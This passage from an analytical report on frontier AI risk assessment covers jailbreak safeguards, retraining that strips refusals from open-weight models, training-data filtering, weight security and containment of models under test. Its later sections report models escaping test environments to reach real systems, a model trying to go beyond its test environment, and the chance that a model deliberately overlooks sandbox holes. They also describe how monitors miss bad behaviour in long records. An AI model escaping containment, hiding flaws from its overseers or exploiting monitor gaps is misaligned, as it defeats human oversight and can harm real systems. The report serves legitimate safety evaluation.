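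Attackers facing safeguards eventually make the same progress as they would without them, but later, and many will have given up by then. The added risk is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

If safeguards made every task take four times as long (an invented figure), someone who persisted for twelve months would get only as far as someone using the model without safeguards would in three.

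| Attacker gives up after | Attempts a year | Success without assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 0.5% | 6% | 1% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.14 | 1.5 | 0.19 |

The unguarded assistant adds 1.36 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.05, so the safeguards remove about 96% of the added risk. The developer would multiply 0.05 by the damage per success and compare the result with its limit. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the ten patient attackers, so the estimate of ten is worth checking.

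Developers have to keep estimating the risk after release, because many more people can then look for jailbreaks. In the plan described by Clymer and colleagues, the developer keeps testing, searches for jailbreaks that others have published or put up for sale, and fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the risk is on course to exceed the limit. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but a one-month response is still fast enough. The risk takes three months to exceed the limit because attackers still have laboratory work to do.

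### How far the assumptions hold

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make each one conservative enough. This seems harder for some assumptions than for others.

The method assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. A capable assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried, and tests of the safeguards would not detect the extra attempts. If attempts in the example doubled, the guarded total would be 0.38, and the added risk would rise from 0.05 to 0.24, nearly five times as much.

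The calculation also assumes that attackers ask a guarded model for everything they would ask an unguarded one. A sensible attacker would look up the easy parts elsewhere and focus on the few answers that only the model can give. Safeguards that delay every request would then slow that attacker much less than the calculation predicts. The developer could allow for this by testing the crucial requests separately, if its experts can identify them.

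The month allowed for a response makes sense for biological weapons, which take a long time to produce, but not for many cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's simulated network, so an attacker with a working jailbreak could finish before the developer had confirmed there was a problem. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle such fast threats, so a developer cannot simply put cyber figures into the same formula.

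Another assumption is that the testers are at least as good as the attackers. This did not hold for Anthropic's third system, because experts outside the reward programme succeeded where its participants had not. The attacker's budget also matters. FAR.AI's $14,000 is less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice, so a finding that no jailbreak exists below $14,000 would not rule out a successful attack by the novice in their own example. It would be even weaker evidence about a state agency, which the method leaves out altogether.

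The safety case also depends on the safeguards staying in place. Clymer and colleagues support this with the developer's commitments and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. But mistakes can also weaken safeguards. In the 2025 Anthropic study, a software error let participants receive some text after a classifier had flagged it. If the weights were stolen, attackers with access to the copy would face no safeguards, so the unguarded column of the example would apply to all of them.

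## Tests of models whose weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer filter or log the model's use, or withdraw it, so its risk assessment has to remain valid for as long as people use the model. The developer also learns much less about misuse, because it hears of a case only if a victim, the police or a researcher reports it.

Publication also changes which version of the model an assessor should test. Developers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently the model refuses dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this figure describes the version the developer released, while a determined attacker can train the refusals away. Many attackers won't need to know how, because people have posted "uncensored" copies of many open models online. The assessor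 therefore has to rate the most dangerous version that others could realistically make, and the most direct way is to try to make that version before others do.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tested how dangerous an attacker could make it by retraining it. They concentrated on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two versions. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model but could not build one like it from scratch. Using OpenAI's best methods, they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was too far from the threshold for extra training to matter.

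Retraining easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests and preserved its general ability. The effect was clearest on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the retrained model exceeded the human experts' score of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released version would have reported a score of about 0%.

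To judge the marginal risk in biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that people could already download. They also compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, using a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 below its High threshold in both fields.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
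|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
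| Professional hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |

The retrained model still did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had built training data specifically for that skill.

In cybersecurity, retraining raised scores on professional hacking exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model failed completely without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and more practice on hacking exercises did little to correct them. Repeated attempts could partly make up for this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three quarters of them. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many, but someone trying to stay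 hidden inside a live network probably couldn't.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field, even after retraining. SecureBio, an outside organization, worked with OpenAI on four of the biology tests, and METR was among the outsiders who gave feedback.

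The study supports the claim of low marginal risk in biology better than the claim that the model was below High. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. But they may well have underestimated what an attacker could achieve with gpt-oss, because they had fairly little specialised data and gave the model only basic tools. They acknowledge that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might have brought further gains. Attackers can also keep the weights for years and apply methods not yet invented in 2025.

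The distance between o3 and the High threshold therefore matters a lot, and the study doesn't measure it. In July 2025, a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If o3 was just below the threshold, a retrained model that matched it on SecureBio's tests was close to the threshold too. In cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparison, so the results don't show how much more gpt-oss could help hackers than the open models they already had.

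Wallace and colleagues warn that risk creep could bring open models to High or Critical capability. They also expect that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. At that point, a retraining test would show that a model is too dangerous to publish, unless its developer had found safeguards that survive retraining.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

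Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start can make a safeguard last, because removing the model's refusals then reveals little. OpenAI partly did this for gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous biosecurity text and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. The halving seems to have had little effect. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests after Wallace and colleagues gave both models the same training not to refuse.

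*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested much more thorough filtering. Researchers from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). One model learned from unfiltered text. For others, software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training text. A gentler one passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which put back those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

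The filtered models knew much less about biology relevant to weapons, but their scores on general tests hardly changed. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). Earlier safeguards that were added after the main training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

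Retraining on harmless text matters too, because companies often adapt a model to their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that retraining their models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The same retraining had no such effect on the filtered models.

Ten thousand steps is a large improvement but still a small obstacle. One attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. That is far below the budget of the attacker in OpenAI's study. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps could almost certainly run many more. They think suitable training text would be harder to get than computing power. The text and test questions used in their experiments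 cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might require rarer expertise. How much of it an attacker would need is unknown.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, these models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods complement each other, but every combination failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. If anyone can find the text with a search engine, the model may add little to what its user could read directly. A model that can interpret and combine twenty technical papers for a novice might add more, but multiple-choice questions about a single passage can't measure how much.

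The results for gpt-oss fit this weakness. OpenAI had filtered its training data, but retraining raised its biology scores, mostly because the retrained model no longer refused requests and could use a web browser. Testing whether filtering protects a powerful model would require an attack as well funded as OpenAI's on a model filtered as strictly as O'Brien's.

O'Brien's models were weak by comparison. The team trained the unfiltered one only until it scored 50% on a standard set of questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the same set. The team removed questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question, so the comparison between filtered and unfiltered models is probably sound, but even the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge. A much larger filtered model might work out the missing facts from the rest of its scientific training.

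Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and fails for tendencies such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests. It also seems poorly suited to hacking, because much of the skill is ordinary programming and persistence, which no developer wants to remove. O'Brien's team also tried adding misleading biology texts to the training data, but the models learned the real material only slightly more slowly under attack, and in many cases their scores on the dangerous questions went up.

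In cybersecurity, where filtering is least promising, safeguards on leading open models hardly hindered AISI's tests, according to its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times was usually enough to get past the refusal. AISI says no current approach guarantees the safety of an open model, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

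### How far open models trail closed ones

In July, AISI mainly wanted to measure how long defenders have before abilities found only in closed models become available without safeguards. It gave models 70 short cyber tasks and placed them in simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the most capable open model at the time. On the short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In The Last Ones, one of the test networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks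 also have no active defenders.

DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the leaders. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months is therefore more accurate for the best open model than for both open models.

Lower prices partly offset the lag. A full run in the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models in the comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the cost of one Claude run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model, although repetition helps only if the model has some chance of completing the attack.

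Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. Its measure combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table also includes earlier and later estimates from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's collection of its work on the subject.

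| Source | Published | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, for models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

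The last two rows come from organisations that used different tests, so they are not evidence that the cyber gap widened between July and October. AISI's own figures, which come from similar tests, show the gap narrowing after 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months.

The general estimates may also be too short. A post on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compares results on public and private tests and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. The post acknowledges that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often access open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them less well than the developers do.

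AISI tested only cyber abilities and warns against extending its result to others, so an assessor who assumed a lag of four to seven months in biology would be guessing. AISI also says the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If the same lag applied to that jump, open models would match it between August and November 2026. If the jump depended on something that open developers lack, such as enough computing power, open models could take much longer.

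In the next test that governments published, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to write exploits and carry out attacks.

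None of these tests included the kind of retraining that OpenAI did on gpt-oss. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Its results are good evidence of what an attacker can do with the published weights today, but weaker evidence of the most dangerous version someone could build from them.

### Three weeks of hosted access for Mistral Large 4

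A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can host the model first, which gives it some time to find problems while it can still decide not to publish. The French company Mistral did this with Large 4 in October 2026. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, the company opened a preview on 6 October, monitored its use and automatically blocked malicious requests. It also planned a private service for leading security firms and state authorities to examine the model's cyber abilities more closely. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that these testers would get a version with fewer restrictions.

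Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days later than planned. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that the published model was an upgrade of the preview, and that Mistral says tests by governments and companies helped improve the model's performance. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral also concedes the model could make real attacks easier and says it adapted the safeguards accordingly.

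So the model changed during the preview, but Mistral kept to its planned form of release. It's hard to tell how much the tests contributed to the changes. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that Mistral was still training the model when the preview opened and expected it to improve rapidly anyway. The continued training also made the preview less useful as a safety check, because Mistral published a more capable model than the one outsiders had first examined.

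Mistral had said that it would publish the weights once security tests were complete, but it had also announced a release date three weeks ahead. Such a schedule leaves time to adjust which requests the model refuses, but much less time to discover a serious danger, build a lasting safeguard and test it against retraining.

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. This figure comes from testing the model as released, so it has the same limitation as the 0% that gpt-oss scored before retraining. The private version with fewer restrictions was a better basis for judging the risk of publication. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, also told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment, which the company had expected and prevented. Now that the weights are public, anyone who runs a downloaded copy has to prevent this without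 Mistral's help.

Even so, Large 4 may have added little cyber risk. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reported that the Large 4 preview scored 50 on a combined cyber index, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were already public, scored 56. Large 4 was ahead on only one of the index's three tests, by 82% to 79%. The upgraded version may have done better.

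### The arguments for and against publication

Mistral argues that everyone should be able to defend themselves with AI. Guillaume Lample, its chief science officer, told Journal du Net that customers sometimes can't use closed models for defence because they have little or no access to them. Stock added that no one can cut off access to a model once copies of its weights are all over the internet. He said he was "not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist". When executives of US companies warned in September that AI could threaten humanity's existence, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed their arguments as self-serving.

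O'Brien and colleagues name transparency, research and a wider distribution of power as benefits of open models. According to AISI, organisations can also run an open model without sending data to its provider, adapt it to their work, and rely on it because the provider can't alter or retire it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs direct access to the weights.

Permanence is also the argument against publication. AISI writes that publishing a highly cyber-capable model "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but does not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. It describes the problem as balancing real benefits against security. Stock acknowledged to reporters that it is "impossible to contain access" after release, which protects users from losing the model but also lets anyone use it.

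The experiments give some evidence that outside scrutiny is valuable. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study why filtering lasts, and nobody outside a company can repeat a retraining experiment without the weights. But a developer can also run such a test before publishing anything, as OpenAI's study shows. The developer could let selected researchers do the same, although they would then depend on its permission.

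Capability tests have almost no bearing on the argument about power, which depends on who can afford to run a model and on what terms. Large 4 is too big for a home computer, and the examples in its documentation use eight graphics processors. Its licence allows commercial use, but anyone offering the model to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Publishing the weights therefore reduces a bank's or ministry's dependence on Mistral's servers more than an individual's. The hardware barrier falls over time, though. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year.

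The tests are most relevant to the argument about defence, where they partly support Mistral. On the test where Large 4 scored 82%, GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, and both had declined some of the tasks in the index. A defender often has to exploit a flaw to prove it is real, and a model that refuses is no use for this. When the closed models did answer, they could do much better than Large 4. On another test in the index, Astra scored 37% and Large 4 scored 16%. A security firm with trusted access to Astra probably has the stronger tool, so publication mainly helps defenders who can't get such access, though it frees attackers from refusals too.

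Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. In an October 2026 experiment by Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The developers had already repaired these flaws, but users were still exposed until the update arrived. Browsers usually update automatically, but the delay is likely to be longer for hospital equipment and other systems that staff have to update by hand.

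## How well weights and test environments are secured

A developer that only hosts its model can still have the weights stolen. The thief could then do everything OpenAI's researchers did to gpt-oss, including training away the refusals, and the developer's filters, logs and account bans would no longer apply. An assessor who gives a hosted model credit for those safeguards is therefore assuming that nobody will steal the weights.

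Theft of a model's weights can be worse than publication. The developer may not notice the theft, and then nobody prepares for a copy without safeguards. The thief may also get a more dangerous model than the public product. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the models AI companies use internally, lists versions that don't refuse requests, versions trained to misbehave for research, and versions retrained on specialised data to find out how dangerous a model could become.

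The invented figures from the first example show how unlikely theft of the weights must be for a risk rating to hold. The yearly risk was 0.5% for a hosted model with perfect security and 3.9% once its weights were freely available. To keep the residual risk below 0.6%, the yearly chance of a theft that makes the weights freely available must be below (0.6 − 0.5) / (3.9 − 0.5), or about 3%. An assessor who accepts the rating should be able to explain why the chance is that low. Developers' public documents are little help here, because they describe controls and types of attacker rather than probabilities.

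### RAND's five levels

Much of the vocabulary for these descriptions comes from RAND, which in 2024 defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
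| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

The "institutions" in the upper levels are mainly state agencies. SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how high a priority the attacker gives to stealing the weights. An intelligence service might treat the theft of a weak model as routine work, but make it a top priority to steal a model that can break into well-defended networks. SL4 security could then fail against an agency that it would normally stop. An SL4 rating therefore becomes a less reliable guide to the chance of theft as a model becomes more dangerous.

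According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the security of frontier AI companies is broadly equivalent to SL3, which is not designed to stop states. This is one outsider's estimate, and individual controls may be much stronger or weaker than that level. The essay credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved software to run on employees' devices. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, but it enforces the limit in the network, and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. A company with a few SL4 controls doesn't have SL4 security overall, because a thief can choose the weakest route.

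Higher security levels cost money, take up staff time and slow research. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April. The remaining staff have to work under the new rules. In a hypothetical case where approvals and repeated sign-ins took 15 minutes of each researcher's eight-hour day, the company would lose about 3% of its research time. Isolating research from the internet could slow it far more, because researchers could no longer freely install software or consult outside services.

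*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that proposals that ignore these burdens will lead to more inertia, and that companies should ask their staff what they could work with. Money seems a less serious obstacle for companies this large, since a funding round in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Slowing down is harder when competitors are only a few months behind.

### Whom Anthropic defends its weights against

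Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that its security programme protects ASL-3 models against most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The claim excludes "sophisticated insiders", state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can build new attacks on previously unknown flaws. The report says that defending against these attackers would require more investment in security than Anthropic has made so far.

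The report defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A junior engineer who can request an hour's access would count, so excluding sophisticated insiders leaves out many of the people best placed to take the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so "broadly SL3" is a generous description of what Anthropic claims.

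According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry protect against insiders, up to and including a company's chief executive.

An excluded attacker still has to get past the same controls, and might fail. The February report names ten, which hinder different steps of a theft. An outsider would usually need an employee's login or device to get in. Staff sign in with hardware keys that don't work on fake login pages, only approved company devices can connect to systems holding the weights, and employees' devices can't run unapproved software. Other controls hinder an intruder who is already inside. Systems of different sensitivity are on separate networks, staff with special privileges have to sign in again every hour, a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and sensitive systems reject stolen credentials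 when the request comes from an unapproved location.

The intruder would then have to move a very large file. Anthropic prevents staff and software from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, limits the rate at which data can leave, and collects logs centrally to look for unusual patterns. A hypothetical two-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. The lower rate would give monitors days rather than hours to notice the theft, though it wouldn't make theft impossible. Rate limits don't protect a written description of a training method, which is small enough to leave the network in a fraction of a second.

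The effect of excluding states depends on what they would do with the weights. In the earlier calculation, freely available weights led to 100 attempts to cause harm a year, each with a 1% chance of success, or 1.0 expected harms. Suppose criminals have a 1% yearly chance of stealing and spreading the weights, which adds 0.01 expected harms. Suppose a state has a 4% chance of stealing them, keeps them secret and makes five attempts to cause harm. If each attempt also has a 1% chance of success, the state adds only 0.04 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.002. But if its professional operators succeed 40% of the time, it adds 0.04 × 5 × 0.4 = 0.08, eight times as much as the criminals.

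Excluding states is therefore easier to justify for weapons built by amateurs than for cyberattacks. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections mainly address the threat from amateur-built weapons. Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls weights and training infrastructure valuable targets for attackers, including "well-resourced state actors".

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors. The update lists the same ten controls and the same excluded attackers in nearly the same words. The weights became more valuable to thieves while the stated protection stayed the same, though Anthropic may have improved its security without saying so. According to the update, Mythos Preview sometimes gets relatively sensitive internal access, which increases the risk of exposing data.

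Anthropic withheld an entire appendix of the February report, including its title, and part of the description of two-person approval, citing public safety for both. In the April document, it again withheld part of the passage on two-person approval, but cited intellectual property protection. Both reasons could be genuine, since details of an approval system might help a thief and might also be commercially valuable. Readers can't tell which reason applies to which missing sentence, or whether a missing sentence describes a strength or a weakness.

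### OpenAI's controls for Astra

OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra in August 2026, when it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* lists stronger protection and encryption of the weights, isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, sandboxes for running the model's code, and more monitoring. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

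The list covers both theft by outsiders and escape by the model, which makes sense for a model with these abilities, but it doesn't say which attackers the controls should stop. This matters for encryption, which protects a stolen disk if the thief doesn't have the key. To run the model, a computer has to decrypt the weights unless it has special hardware that keeps them protected, and an insider who controls that computer may be able to copy them. Saying that the weights are encrypted therefore doesn't establish that they are well protected from insiders.

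OpenAI also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra before deployment. Those evaluations concern the model's cyber capabilities, so they could confirm that Astra needs strong protection without showing that OpenAI provides it.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check whether a developer has published a description of its security and whether that description has changed, and some can check more. Anthropic has met ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. This is evidence of orderly procedures, but it doesn't show that the weights have withstood a skilled attempt to steal them. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, also describes how the company protects weights, so regulators have a written statement to hold it to.

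Some reviewers can read the withheld passages. In April, Anthropic said it would show them to its internal Stress-Testing Team, its technical employees more broadly, and some external reviewers, and ask the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the February report, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR's review concerned the automation of research, so it isn't evidence that the weights are secure.

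The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the company had not fully answered several security questions. One was which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach. An assessor would need the answer to judge how much damage such a model could do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in the company's risk reports (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August 2026 edition, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things that it didn't have to disclose, and reaches a moderately positive view on the presumption that the company hasn't silently left out the worst. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),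 notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its misuse classifiers that it had earlier failed to notice. Because a company can overlook a gap like this, an honest list of its security controls doesn't prove that they all work.

Three years without a theft of model weights is weak evidence of good security, even if the company would have noticed any theft. A company with a 5% chance of theft each year would have about an 86% chance of getting through three years without one, and a company with a 20% chance each year would still have about a 51% chance.

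A direct test would provide better evidence. The developer could store a dummy file as large as the weights under the same protection, pay outside attackers to try to steal it, and report their budget, their starting access and how far they got. Giving some of them an ordinary employee's login would test the defenses against insiders. The result would resemble the expert hours that AISI reports for jailbreaks, and an assessor could compare it from year to year without needing details that would help a real thief.

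### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can reproduce some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights. The rival trains its own model on the hosted model's answers, a process called distillation. The copy is imperfect because it learns only from what the answers contain, but the rival holds the copy's weights.

According to *The Zero-Day Monster*, an article on the launch of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated 16 million unauthorised exchanges through roughly 24,000 fake accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee, and Google reported a significant rise in attempts on its models in the last quarter of 2025. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because the evidence is in the accusers' own logs.

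Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account. Spread over 100 days, that would be fewer than seven a day, which is normal for a customer. Limiting each account's use would have achieved little, so developers have to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or similar series of questions. A rival can also spread its requests over several providers. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum.

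Misuse classifiers give some protection against the transfer of dangerous knowledge to a rival that trains on a model's answers. If a classifier blocks answers about making a pathogen, the rival can't train on them. Classifiers protect less well against the transfer of hacking skills, since a developer can hardly refuse to help its customers write ordinary code.

Commey's calculation counts distillation, along with theft and foreign releases, as a way for attackers to obtain a substitute for a model. This is reasonable for estimating how long a delay will keep a capability from them. But if an assessor simply adds the distilled copy to the list of existing models, the original will look safer. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 attempts had a substitute and the other 40 counted towards the developer's marginal risk. If a distilled copy served 20 of those 40, the marginal risk would fall by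 half, even though the developer's own service had helped to create the copy.

Stolen weights cause the same problem. Once a thief has spread them, publishing the model adds almost nothing to what attackers can do. To avoid rewarding leaks, an assessor should count copying as a consequence of the hosted release, and compare the current risk with the risk if the developer had never offered the model. Estimating how much the hosted model's answers contributed to a copy is difficult. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of capable models, but the number of exchanges with Claude doesn't show how much of that capability came from it.

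### Keeping models inside their tests

A model in training or testing can also be a security threat, because its code runs inside the company. The developer has to keep the model out of other systems as well as keep outsiders away from the weights, and some controls do both. For example, a limit on outgoing data slows down anyone stealing the weights, and would also slow down a model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer.

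Containment matters most when other safeguards are absent, such as when assessors turn them off for a test. In a cyber test, the assessors also give the model hacking tools and a target, and its task may lead it to look for holes in the sandbox.

Anthropic runs Mythos Preview's actions during reinforcement learning and evaluations in sandboxes that aren't supposed to have general access to its computer clusters. In April, it acknowledged that staff might sometimes misconfigure these sandboxes, and that a model as competent as Mythos Preview could then escape. Anthropic increasingly uses Mythos Preview itself to find such mistakes, and expects that the model would be "somewhat likely to fail to break out". That expectation assumes that the model doesn't deliberately overlook holes, so part of the case for containment depends on the model's own good behaviour. An assessor should want people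 or a different model to search for holes too.

Monitoring can catch what isolation misses, but it also has gaps. Anthropic's automated review of internal use does not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. A separate system monitors training, but Anthropic says it might miss rare escapes. The company also logs everything the model does in training and most of what it does in evaluations, which helps investigators afterwards but doesn't block actions as they happen.

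Monitors have particular difficulty with long records. On a hard set of 20 test cases, two versions of Anthropic's monitor caught 90% and 87% of the bad behaviour. When testers placed roughly 200,000 tokens of harmless material both before and after the bad behaviour, the rates fell to 5% and 32%. Anthropic considers this test unrealistic because, in practice, the monitor runs many times during a record. Even so, an assessor shouldn't apply the 90% figure to an agent that works for days unless the developer has tested the monitor on records of that length.

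People can also read only a small part of what the monitors flag. In February, Anthropic's system flagged about 10,000 items a week. Software removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records. In one test with invented examples, the first filter caught 91% of subtle attacks, but the test didn't cover the rest of the process. By April, a small test had found that a later stage forwarded four out of five planted attacks.

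In the summer of 2026, several developers' reviews found that models had escaped test environments and reached real systems. The best-known case is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its own cases partly to "a failure of operational security" and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both causes matter for a risk rating, because proper isolation would have prevented access to real systems and a better-behaved model would have been less likely to use that access.

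Fortune reports that Anthropic has since cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. This is safer than blocking known dangers, because if someone forgets a setting, the connection stays closed. The company has also built a tool that monitors a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's new monitoring is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause the activity if they can't resolve the alert in time. Anthropic's tool should act sooner, but it will also end some harmless runs, and researchers may not tolerate it if this happens too often.

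Anthropic plans to have METR review the incidents independently. A useful review would check whether staff have closed the known security holes and whether new test environments are isolated by default, even when a tired engineer or an outside contractor sets them up.

### The work announced on 30 November

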